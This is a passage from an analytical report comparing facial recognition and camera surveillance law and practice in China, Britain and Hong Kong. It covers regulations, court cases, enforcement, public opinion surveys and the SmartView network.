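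The regulation's penalties are small for businesses and less clearly defined for the police. Someone who installs a camera without the right to do so must remove it and delete the footage. If they refuse, the police can confiscate it and fine an individual up to 5,000 yuan or an organisation up to 20,000 yuan. The 20,000 yuan fine, about $2,760, is the highest in the regulation, according to a Law Library of Congress summary in Backer (2025), *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System*. If the camera is in a forbidden place such as a changing room, the police confiscate the equipment at once and fine an individual at least 5,000 yuan. Operators who fail to register can be fined up to 10,000 yuan, but only if they ignore an order to do so.

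If police officers misuse a system, their superiors or another responsible department must order them to stop and must discipline those responsible. Serious cases can lead to prosecution. Anyone may report an officer, but the regulation does not give that person a hearing or an independent body to appeal to.

### The facial recognition measures

A camera that only records falls under the video regulation. If software also compares faces, a second set of rules applies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Public Security issued these rules together, and they took effect on 1 June 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025).

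Users of facial recognition must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, and choose the method that affects people least. If they rely on consent, they must let people withdraw it easily, and must get a parent's consent for a child under 14. They must assess the risks in advance and keep the assessment for at least three years. They must normally store face data on the recognition device and not send it over the internet. Once they hold face data on 100,000 people, they have 30 working days to register with the internet regulator at provincial level or above.

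People who do not want to verify their identity with their face must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. The measures define identity verification as comparing one face with one stored record. The right to an alternative does not cover "identification", which means searching for a face among many records. A resident can therefore ask to use a key card at a gate, but cannot use this right to opt out of face searches by street cameras.

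The measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms. Researchers therefore avoid the measures' more specific duties, but the Personal Information Protection Law still applies to them, so CSET goes a little too far in calling the exemption a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use.

The final version is looser than the 2023 draft. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* (2025) notes that it changed the scope and the registration threshold and dropped several detailed provisions. The threshold rose from 10,000 faces to 100,000. The draft would also have restricted using facial recognition to analyse people's race, ethnicity or religion, with exceptions for national and public security. The final measures do not mention ethnicity. Police in Sanmenxia, who used software to look for Uyghurs, could probably have claimed one of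 the exceptions, but the draft rule would still have limited private users.

### At the gate of a housing estate

If the property company on a Hangzhou housing estate replaces key cards with face scanners, it needs each resident's separate consent, because it has no obvious statutory duty to scan them. It must tell residents why it wants their face data, how long it will keep the data and how they can withdraw consent.

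If key cards work well at a housing estate, Chinese law does not let the company running it make face scans the only way in. The company must offer residents who refuse a scan an alternative that is nearly as convenient. Making a resident wait ten minutes while a guard checks a paper list would not be enough. An estate of 5,000 residents is far below the registration threshold, so the internet regulator may not know about the scanners until someone complains.

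If the company still insists, she can complain to the regulator or sue, and she has a good chance of getting her key card back. If she claims damages, the company must prove it was not at fault. The regulator can order the company to stop and fine it up to one million yuan if it refuses. In serious cases the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue.

Her position would be weaker if the police or the city had told the company to install the scanners. Lee and Zhou describe how local governments have required hotels to scan guests' faces and compare them with police records, to enforce real-name registration rules. A hotel can then argue that it is fulfilling a legal obligation, one of the grounds for not needing consent. Lee and Zhou think it is unclear whether hotels really have this right, and a guest at the reception desk is unlikely to find out.

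### Under a police camera

In China, local governments must provide cameras on main roads. Police do not need consent to compare the faces of people passing a police camera with a watchlist, and they can say that this is part of their duty to prevent crime.

There should be a sign, but it only has to tell people about the equipment. The police can withhold other information if disclosing it would impede their work, so people may never learn that the police compared their faces with a watchlist, or which one. The facial recognition measures require a search to be necessary, but neither they nor the video regulation specifies who may be on a watchlist, how similar two faces must be before an officer stops someone, or how soon the system must delete the faces of people who do not match. The police may have internal rules on these matters, but the public can't read them.

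People can ask the police for their own records, but the police can refuse on grounds of secrecy or because disclosure would hamper their work. Anyone who believes the police broke the law can complain to their superiors, who can order them to correct the problem and discipline the officers. The law provides no fine for a police bureau, though it might let a regulator fine a property company 50 million yuan.

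### Guo Bing and the wildlife park

Guo Bing, a law professor, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park in 2019. The park then replaced fingerprint entry with facial recognition, and he sued in what became known as China's first facial recognition lawsuit. In November 2020 a district court found that the park had broken its contract by changing the terms unilaterally. But it found no breach of data protection rules, because Guo had let the park photograph him when he bought the pass.

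On appeal in April 2021, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court went further, holding that facial data was more sensitive than most personal data and that the park was liable for using Guo's without his consent. His compensation was only 1,038 yuan. *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* (Shen, 2021) reports that the court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away visitors who refused to provide facial data. The court did not accept Guo's argument that the park's use of facial recognition was unlawful in itself.

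The case mattered more as a signal. State television and the Supreme People's Court named it one of ten benchmark cases of 2021, and state media said people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition".

### The Supreme People's Court's interpretation

In summer 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on how lower courts should decide civil cases about facial recognition, which took effect on 1 August. Hotels, shopping centres, airports and similar places may not scan faces without legal authority. Victims can ask for damages and for an order to stop. If a property company makes face scans the only way into an estate, courts should support a resident who wants another way in. Those who use facial recognition can escape liability on grounds such as public security.

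Courts have applied the rule on housing estates. In 2022 an appeal court in Tianjin ordered a property company to delete a resident's face data and provide another means of entry. Prosecutors can also act for many residents at once. Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* reports that in March 2021 prosecutors in Jiangmen, in Guangdong, began a public interest case against estates that had collected residents' faces. These cases are good evidence that people can hold businesses to account, although few will go to court for a key card or an award as small as Guo's.

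### Why claims against the police are hard to bring

In 2020 the law professor Lao Dongyan persuaded the managers of her housing estate to let residents enter without a face scan. She had less success challenging the Beijing subway's plan, announced in 2019, to use facial recognition to sort passengers for security checks. Lao argued that the transport authority had no power to do this without a public hearing, and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal.

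The authority delayed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced a voluntary version at several stations in 2022. Passengers who registered their faces could use a faster lane. Those who did not register could still take the train, and Lao's criticism may have contributed to that, though Lee and Zhou count the outcome as a failure. Weibo later suspended Lao's account.

Lao objected to a plan that the authorities had announced, but someone who wants to sue over police surveillance must first find out about it, and the police can usually refuse to tell them. They must then find a court that will hear the case. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation covers only civil disputes, while claims against government departments go through administrative courts. DigiChina reports that in December 2020 the top court added privacy and personal information to its list of civil claims but not to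 its list of administrative claims. Because the new law covers state bodies and provides for compensation, Horsley thought it might remove the doubt about whether courts would hear these cases.

Claimants face other obstacles. Administrative courts cannot hear cases about national defence or foreign policy, and judges avoid matters of national security. The courts also cannot review what police do under the criminal procedure law, so the police can avoid review of a facial recognition search by treating it as part of a criminal investigation. A claimant whose case is heard still has to show that the surveillance was unnecessary, while the police hold the evidence. Chinese courts are also under the leadership of the Communist Party, which has made the camera network a priority.

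The closest thing to a victory over police surveillance came from the national legislature. According to Jia (2024), in *Authoritarian Privacy*, one of its offices declared that local rules allowing traffic police to search drivers' phones were unlawful because they violated the privacy of correspondence. This restricted officers, but phones have explicit constitutional protection through the right to private correspondence, and faces in public do not have any such protection.

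### Leaks and sales

People with access to China's police data sometimes sell it. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell records from a Shanghai police database for about $200,000 in bitcoin, claiming they covered a billion people. Reporters called people listed in a sample, and several confirmed their details, but the total was never verified. Censors blocked discussion of the leak on social media. In 2019 a Dutch researcher found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a facial recognition company, with the identity numbers and recent locations of more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang.

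In 2024 researchers at SpyCloud, an American security company, described advertisements on the messaging app Telegram seeking Chinese police and telecoms employees willing to sell records. Officers who sell records commit a crime, and courts have convicted some of them. This prohibition is one of the clearest legal limits on individual police officers, though it protects the state's control of its data as much as anyone's privacy.

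Private businesses also collect facial data. In April 2025, People's Daily described a home-renovation company whose cameras recognised customers in all its shops, letting staff see how often they had visited and how they had negotiated. The newspaper also reported that criminals were selling facial data online for 0.5 yuan per face. Criminals can use leaked data with AI face-swapping software to impersonate people. Victims can't change their faces as they would a leaked password, so they depend largely on banks to require another form of verification as well.

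### Enforcement since 2025

Regulators have since concentrated on businesses. In March 2025, four central agencies announced a campaign against misuse of personal information, covering facial recognition in public places. In May, Beijing's police proposed penalties under the video regulation based on three grades of seriousness, with installing a camera without permission in the middle grade. In June 2026, regulators introduced security labels of one to three stars for internet-connected cameras. Laboratories must check, among other things, that a camera masks sensitive data during live viewing. The scheme excludes cameras for public safety and law enforcement, according to ChinaTechNews's *China Tightens Privacy Controls on Smart Cameras with Surveillance State Security Labels* (2026).

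It is hard to tell how often regulators enforce the facial recognition measures, because there seem to be no national figures for complaints, registrations or fines. There also seems to be no published case of a police bureau being ordered under either set of 2025 rules to remove a camera or delete its face data, though superiors may have given such orders privately.

The 2025 measures for private users of facial recognition encourage businesses to verify people through the national population database or a state digital identity service, so that they collect less facial data themselves. This would reduce the number of shops and apps that could leak it, but would also give the state a larger role in everyday identity checks. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* describes this overlap between privacy protection and surveillance.

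### Does the law restrain the state?

Scholars broadly agree that the Personal Information Protection Law restrains companies, but they disagree about whether it also limits the state. Creemers (2022), in *China's emerging data protection framework*, finds that the law mainly governs relations between large technology companies and consumers and helps to prevent cybercrime. In his view, it does not meaningfully constrain what data the state collects and uses.

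Lee and Zhou call the system "asymmetric" because businesses face lawsuits and large fines, while state bodies mostly answer to their superiors and can cite public security. They attribute this partly to the official view that rights come from the state, and partly to rules that make people use their real names for phones and internet accounts. They also doubt that judges or legislators would roll back technology that the government has already invested so much in.

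Horsley is more hopeful about ordinary administration. She accepted in early 2021 that the duties on state bodies were "largely aspirational" and that few people win lawsuits against the government. But she thought the law built on rules that already had some effect, such as the right to correct government records and the prosecution of officials who sell data. Unsuccessful lawsuits can also lead departments to improve their practices.

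Jia argues that China's leaders adopted privacy law to maintain the surveillance state. In his account, they use it to present themselves as protecting citizens from criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments. Public anger over data abuse therefore leads to real enforcement, which makes the central government's own surveillance easier to accept. This explanation fits much of the evidence on both sides. It would explain why state media celebrated Guo's victory, and why a national office could overrule local traffic police without weakening the camera network.

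His theory is hard to test, because a government that sincerely wanted to protect privacy would also prosecute data thieves and fine companies. A better test is what happens when surveillance serves the authorities' own purposes. The officials who used health codes to stop the bank protest in Henan received administrative and Party punishments, so the lower-level checks Horsley describes can work. But the officials' superiors decided on the punishment, and they punished an abuse that had already embarrassed them. The bank's customers had no comparable way to challenge the health-code system itself.

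## Do the two systems differ in kind?

The bank customers in Henan had no independent court in which to challenge the health codes, whereas Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to one and won. The main question in comparisons of Britain and China is often whether such differences make the two camera systems different in kind or only in degree. A difference in kind would remain even if Britain had as many cameras as China, equally long watchlists and equally loose rules, while a difference of degree would disappear.

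### The two arguments

The argument for a difference in kind has three premises:

- Independent courts can make British police change what they do, and no outside body can do this to Chinese police.
- British police use cameras against crime and danger, while Chinese police also use them to protect the Communist Party's rule.
- The British public consents to the cameras, and the Chinese public has no way to refuse them.

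Writers who hold this view tend to assume it rather than argue for it. The American lawyers Ashley Deeks and Shannon Togawa Mercer, who had already discussed facial recognition in China, asked in Lawfare how "a responsible, privacy-respecting state" would use it, and looked to Britain for an answer. Paul Bischoff of Comparitech told Verdict that London watches people because of crime, while China does so more to manage its population. The claim about consent comes mainly from the British authorities.

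The argument for a difference of degree also has three premises:

- Both countries use the same technology.
- Authorities extend surveillance systems beyond their original purposes.
- Governments can change the rules that protect people.

Campaigners often liken the two systems only briefly. Silkie Carlo, for example, called LFR "China-style mass surveillance" in Big Brother Watch's *Live facial recognition is one of the most serious threats* (2020). Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) make the comparison in much more detail in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They studied six systems, including Britain's LFR vans and the IJOP in Xinjiang, at ten stages from the first idea to current use. They found that the same features enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. The shared features included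 police use of other departments' records, gaps in regulation, human checks that staff neglect, and software that encodes traits such as ethnicity.

But Sania and colleagues compared how governments designed and ran the systems, not their scale, purpose or impact. Their study can show that an LFR van and the IJOP share a weakness, such as a careless human check, but not that the weakness does similar harm. A careless check might delay a shopper in Croydon for twenty minutes but send someone in Kashgar to a camp.

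### Whether anyone can stop the police

Sania and colleagues call a safeguard "symbolic" if nobody meaningfully enforces it. One test is whether the police ever lose in court. British police sometimes do, as in *Bridges*. John Catt, a peace campaigner with no convictions, spent about nine years trying to make the police delete their records of the demonstrations he had attended. He lost in the UK Supreme Court in 2015 but won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2019. No comparable judgment against Chinese police seems to exist.

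These victories did not stop the surveillance. South Wales Police rewrote their rules and went back to using LFR, and the High Court approved the Met's rules when Shaun Thompson and Carlo challenged them. Although their challenge failed, it made the Met explain publicly how it chooses its hotspots.

A government with a majority could also remove most of these protections, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Even some supporters of a new law want rules that are easy to revise. In *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology*, Gikay (2023) preferred flexible secondary legislation or local policies to rigid statutory rules. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, submitted to the Home Office, Gikay (2026) wanted Parliament to set the general rules and main safeguards but leave the details to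 regulations, codes and local policies. He opposes bans and thinks campaigners have exaggerated the dangers, but he too wants someone independent to authorise the deployments that need the closest scrutiny.

A legal protection has value now even if a government could later remove it. A British government would also have to remove it in public, through a bill that opponents could attack and that could lose the government votes. In China the Party leads the courts as well as the police, so it can keep judges away from a subject without changing any published law. The premise about courts has the best evidence of any on either side, although court protection helps only people who know about the surveillance and can pay for a case or find someone who will.

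### Purposes that expand

British authorities use surveillance for more than fighting crime and preventing danger. Police kept records on Catt although he was a peaceful protester, and immigration officers now use live facial recognition against people who may have overstayed a visa.

London's congestion charge is a good example of function creep, in which an existing system is gradually put to new uses. When its cameras began operating in 2003, they were used only to check that drivers had paid. In 2007 the home secretary let the Metropolitan Police receive the data in bulk for national security, and in the 2010s the mayor let the police use it against ordinary crime as well.

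Gikay proposes to limit this kind of expansion by requiring police to get approval before searching for faces in other bodies' databases, with higher-level approval for riskier searches. The requirement would cover the passport database, which forces have searched under the present rules. It would address the use of administrative records for law enforcement, a feature that Sania and colleagues found in both democracies and autocracies.

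Surveillance is sometimes scaled back after it expands. British police cut the time they store number-plate records from two years to one, and Birmingham residents got the Project Champion cameras removed. Both reversals depended on the police having stated a purpose that others could hold them to.

It is often hard to say that a Chinese camera network has expanded beyond its purpose, because the purpose was so broad to begin with. The 2015 guideline for Sharp Eyes already included "social management" and social stability among its aims. The Henan officials' use of red health codes is a clearer case of expansion, because the codes were supposed to control disease.

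The two systems do differ in purpose, but by less than the argument requires. British police have watched protesters and concealed the aim of a scheme, though their published watchlist categories include no group comparable to China's petitioners.

### What surveys show about consent

British police are supposed to work "by consent". The Home Office explained in 2012 that this means the general consent of the public, which no individual can withdraw. The first Surveillance Camera Code applied the idea to cameras in 2013, adding that the public's consent must be informed and that operators must not assume it.

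Surveys show more acceptance of surveillance in China than in the UK, but they don't measure consent. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports an online survey of 6,633 people in four countries, conducted in August and September 2019 with samples resembling each country's internet users. In the table, the acceptance rates come from *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, and the disapproval rates come from Freie Universität Berlin, where Kostka works. The last column is from the World Values Survey, which asked whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas.

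| Country | Accept facial recognition | Disapprove of it | Say governments should "definitely" have the right to video surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 8% | 43% |
| United States | 50% | 25% | 23% |
| Britain | 48% | 23% | 35% |
| Germany | 38% | 32% | 26% |

People also use facial recognition to unlock phones and pay for shopping, so the acceptance figures do not measure support for police watchlists. Kostka and colleagues found that people in all four countries thought more about convenience and security than about state control. People who approve of the technology may still want to be able to refuse it. In a study of 6,100 Chinese people that Kostka and colleagues cite, 75 per cent wanted the option to identify themselves in a traditional way, and 83 per cent wanted more control over their data.

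Chinese respondents may also hide their opinions. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They show one group a few harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as one supporting the Party. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer.

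Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70 per cent in the list experiments. A similar drop of 20 to 40 points would put Chinese acceptance of facial recognition between 27 and 47 per cent, slightly or well below Britain's. This is only an illustration, because criticising facial recognition is less dangerous than criticising the Party, and there seems to be no list experiment on street cameras.

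Honest support may still depend on what people know. China's social credit system is a set of schemes for rating how far people and companies obey rules. When Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao told Chinese students that the government could use the system for repression, their support for it fell. State media seldom report such uses, so it is hard to treat Chinese citizens' approval as the informed consent that the British code requires.

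Even so, Chinese opinion is not uniform. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* found opponents of digital technologies in both democratic and authoritarian states, and opposition was more common among people who distrusted their government. Biometric Update's *Different responses worldwide to facial recognition in criminal justice, report suggests* describes a PLOS One study which found that people in different countries reasoned in broadly similar ways about facial recognition in criminal justice. But the study included Chinese participants only in focus groups, and its survey of more than 3,000 people covered Britain, Australia and the United States.

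British support is conditional. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of 4,109 adults for *Beyond face value* (2019), 49 per cent supported police use of facial recognition if there were appropriate safeguards. The Home Office later surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales about their awareness of the technology and how acceptable they found different uses. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) draws on this survey and the public consultation, and reports public support for a specific law. Wanting Parliament to regulate LFR does not imply accepting its use under rules that the police wrote.

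Elections are better evidence of consent, since voters can act on their opinions. In Dyfed-Powys, a candidate for police commissioner won in 2016 after promising to bring back monitored cameras. But votes on cameras are rare, and in November 2025 the government announced that it would abolish elected police commissioners in 2028. British people can refuse surveillance in principle, but nobody has asked them directly whether they accept live facial recognition.

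### The same cameras in different systems

Many British public bodies use Chinese cameras. Using replies to freedom of information requests, Big Brother Watch reported in 2022 that nearly three-quarters of councils had equipment made by Hikvision or Dahua. Both companies also supplied surveillance equipment in Xinjiang.

In November 2022 ministers told departments to stop installing such cameras at sensitive sites. In 2023 the government said that equipment from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law must be removed from sensitive central government sites, according to Comparitech's *Surveillance Studies & Research*. That law requires Chinese organisations to help the intelligence services. The order did not cover ordinary council, school or hospital cameras.

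Ministers worried that China might see footage from cameras in Britain. Replacing a Hikvision camera with one from another country deals with that risk, but it does not change what British police may do with the footage.

Democracies also took up the technology early. London had street cameras with facial recognition in 1998, according to Lawfare, seven years before Skynet began. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) cites a 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found AI surveillance in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. The study recorded only whether a country used such technology, so one city's pilot scheme could put a country in the same group as China. Advanced democracies are also richer and can afford more equipment.

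The suppliers of the matching software differ more between the two countries. The Met's NeoFace comes from the Japanese company NEC, and the Cognitec software behind the Police National Database is German. Chinese police buy mostly from Chinese companies. But the products work in much the same way. They compare face templates and flag a possible match when the similarity score reaches a threshold.

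The larger difference is in what the cameras connect to. British police usually have to ask a council for its Hikvision footage, while Chinese police may be able to open such footage directly. The two countries therefore use the same camera technology, but their systems as a whole are only partly the same. The gap would narrow if the Home Office's planned national matching service made it much easier for officers to search faces from the street.

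### Pei's case for organisation over devices

Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that China's control depends more on organisation and informants than on technology. In his account, a dictator needs a secret police strong enough to watch opponents but not strong enough to seize power. China therefore divides the work among several security agencies, ordinary police stations and civilians, with Party committees coordinating them. The Party has branches in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, so it can recruit informants cheaply almost anywhere. Pei uses figures that some local authorities published to estimate that roughly 1 per cent of the population, or about 14 million people, are informants.

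The timing supports his account. The Party rebuilt its control after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and kept it through the 1990s, when China had no Skynet and police stations had few computers. His account also fits Xinjiang, where home visits and phone searches supplied much of the information that led to detention.

His estimate is uncertain because the places that published figures may not be typical and some registered informants probably report very little. Technology may also add more than he suggests. *AI-tocracy* found that police facial recognition reduced unrest somewhat, though it could not separate the software's effect from that of informers.

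Britain has also used informers and undercover officers against political groups. A public inquiry is examining about 140 officers who infiltrated more than 1,000 groups from 1968 onwards, in some cases through sexual relationships with members. That was a serious abuse, but it involved far fewer people than the Chinese system Pei describes.

If Pei is right, Britain could buy every kind of device China uses and still lack the people who make the system work. This supports the view that the two systems differ in kind, but for a reason that has little to do with courts, stated purposes or consent. It also gives less reason to fear that a country becomes like China by installing cameras.

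AI could change this by doing some of the informants' work. A police tender in Datong, in northern China, lists cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the Financial Times that the thinking behind China's surveillance was becoming more sweeping. Such software can pick out a stranger on the street, but it can't report a private conversation as an informant can.

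### Hong Kong

Hong Kong is the hardest case for either argument, because it has British-style law under Chinese rule. Its courts apply the common law, and it has a bill of rights and a privacy law from the 1990s. Police arrested more than 10,000 people there over the 2019 pro-democracy protests, according to Biometric Update's *Hong Kong to increase the number of facial recognition cameras*. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that lets the city's chief executive choose which judges may hear security cases and bars courts from reviewing the decisions of the committee in charge of national security.

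Hong Kong police launched SmartView, their street-camera network, in 2024. They first planned to have 2,000 cameras by the end of that year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police chief Raymond Siu backs government plan*. News Made Clear's *Hong Kong police roll out facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that by 6 November 2026 they had installed about 10,000 and connected another 10,000 belonging to other public bodies. Ten days later they activated facial recognition across the network, but they do not run it on every camera.

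Hong Kong plans to have about 60,000 cameras by 2028, or eight for every 1,000 residents. That is fewer than the 13.4 per 1,000 that Comparitech gives for London. But The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network* reports that Joe Chow, the police commissioner, confirmed that the city was aiming for mainland China's camera density and said "the more cameras, the better".

The main sources for the SmartView rules are police briefings and a statement to a state newspaper, both reported by Zhao (2026) in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*. On paper, several of these rules resemble the Met's.

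| Matter | Met's live facial recognition | Hong Kong's SmartView |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A senior officer approves each operation | An officer of at least inspector rank approves each use |
| Whom police may look for | Categories in a detailed public policy | People sought in criminal investigations and high-risk missing people |
| Human review | An officer checks an alert before stopping anyone | Officers review results and use other methods of investigation before acting |
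| Face data | The system deletes faces that do not match at once | Police keep face data for up to 180 days |
| Public evidence | A log of operations and alerts | Totals of cases and arrests for the whole network |

The inspector who approves a search in Hong Kong is more junior than the officer who authorises a British operation. But the Met's approval covers a list of more than 15,000 images, while each approval in Hong Kong seems to cover a particular search. Zhao reports that only a small number of trained officers there can use the function, and that the force logs and reviews every use.

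According to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), police can use SmartView to search for a suspect in stored footage from chosen cameras and times, or to get an alert when a person next appears. In an October trial, police entered a photograph of a person in their eighties who had left a care home, and found them within 90 minutes of the missing-person report.

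The 180-day record is more worrying, partly because it is unclear whose faces it covers. Police delete ordinary footage after at most 31 days, but they keep the software's photographs for 180 days, along with the place, the time and the person's facial characteristics. If the record covers only people for whom officers have approved a search, it resembles a case file. If it covers everyone who passes a camera while the software is running, police could choose someone in December and look up where they had been since June.

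The police justified the longer period by saying that some cases they investigate may be six months or a year old. That reason fits the broader record better, because someone who becomes a suspect in December was probably not one in June. But the police also say they lack the computing power to run the software everywhere, so even a broad record would have large gaps.

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal considered it crucial that unmatched faces were deleted almost instantly, so a British force that kept everyone's faces for six months might well lose in court. But British police already keep this kind of record for cars, because they store number-plate reads for twelve months.

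Hong Kong is also moving from the British way of collecting footage to the mainland's. Investigators have had to contact different departments for recordings. *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), a Legislative Council paper from the Security Bureau and the police, calls this "time-consuming and strenuous". Under the plan, investigators would directly search footage from housing estates, tunnels and the airport. At least four shopping centres have agreed to connect their cameras. They must put up signs saying that they record, but can choose whether to tell shoppers about the link to the police.

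The stated purposes of surveillance are wider in Hong Kong than in Britain. The Hong Kong Police Force's *SmartView* page puts national security ahead of preventing and detecting crime. Any government has to protect national security, but in Hong Kong people have gone to prison under security laws for political activity that would be legal in Britain. The courts there also have less power over the government on national security than in any other area.

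There is little visible outside supervision. The police promise "robust" internal guidelines on their web page. In its guidance, the privacy commissioner's office asks camera operators to consider necessity, proportionality and transparency, and to have strong justification before using facial recognition or tracking individuals (PCPD, 2025). The police said the commissioner had found no legal problem with connecting the malls, but as of 8 November the commissioner had apparently not said so publicly. In Britain, by contrast, William Webster publicly warned the Met about live facial recognition before the march in May.

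Hong Kong's courts still have some independence. In March 2025 the Court of Final Appeal overturned the convictions of three organisers of the city's Tiananmen vigil who had refused to give information to the national security police. It ruled that the prosecution had blacked out so much of its evidence that they could not have a fair trial. A mainland court would be very unlikely to rule this way. But winning such a case is much harder than it was for Bridges, and someone watched through SmartView may never learn enough to bring one.

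Written rules on approval, logging and human review do not put Hong Kong's system in the same category as Britain's, because what matters is whether someone outside the police can enforce them. Hong Kong has less enforcement from outside the police than Britain but more than the mainland. This intermediate case does not prove that the British and mainland systems are alike, but it shows that a place can move towards the mainland's system while keeping its common-law courts.

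The cameras' recent history shows how quickly this can happen. In August 2019 protesters sawed down one of Hong Kong's new "smart lampposts" because they feared it would watch them, and officials replied that the lampposts had no facial recognition. Some of SmartView's cameras are now mounted on smart lampposts. According to RTHK (2026), Chow said on a television programme that society had broadly opposed cameras 20 or 30 years ago but that "times have changed". Opinion may have changed, but people in Hong Kong also have more reason now to keep their objections to themselves.

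Hong Kong's officials use Britain to justify the network. Both the police page and the paper for legislators list Britain among the places where street cameras have long helped the police. Britain's example can therefore make a camera network elsewhere look normal, even where the safeguards are weaker than Britain's.

### Unequal evidence

Information about the two countries comes from different sources, and each set has its own bias. Information about the UK comes largely from disclosure and litigation, including freedom of information replies, the Met's deployment log, the laboratory tests and the judgments in *Bridges* and *Thompson*. Information about China comes mostly from tenders, leaked documents and interviews, often with people who have left the country.

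Tenders show what officials wanted to buy, so they can exaggerate what the police can do. Leaks come disproportionately from the most repressive places, because those places attract the most researchers and people willing to take risks. On the other hand, secrecy hides abuses that nobody has leaked. British disclosure covers errors and costs well but private cameras and the intelligence services poorly, and the police decide what goes into the log.

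Britain can look worse than China in some respects simply because it publishes more. Published figures show that eight of the Met's ten false alerts in a year involved black people. Nobody outside the Chinese police can work out the equivalent figure for a Chinese city, and its absence is not evidence that the Chinese system is accurate.

It also encourages unfair comparisons, such as Xinjiang with Croydon. Croydon is better compared with an ordinary district like Changning in Shanghai, where police were still trying to connect cameras owned by others. The nearest British equivalent to Xinjiang is probably Northern Ireland between 1971 and 1975, when the authorities interned nearly 2,000 people without trial, a little over 0.1 per cent of the population. Leaked files suggest that more than 12 per cent of ethnic minority adults in Xinjiang's Konasheher county were in detention in 2018. An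 elected government also detained people without trial, but the share detained was roughly a hundred times smaller.

Sania and colleagues had the same problem with evidence. They could study only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they acknowledge gaps in what is known about covert and controversial systems. This kind of comparison is better for finding features that two systems share than for establishing how often each causes harm.

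The gap in evidence between the two countries also partly reflects a difference between the systems themselves. British police publish some figures by choice, but they have to answer information requests and give evidence in court, which Chinese police can usually decline to do.

Hong Kong again falls between the two systems. Its paper for legislators gives the cost of expanding SmartView as HK$4.07 billion, about US$520 million, and itemises it down to officers' training. But Chow will not disclose exactly what the system can do, in case people learn how to evade it. The police also proposed to choose the contractor without an open tender, because the network has "a direct bearing on national security". If they did so, researchers may never get the kind of tender documents that revealed the 999 watchlists in Xiaoshan.
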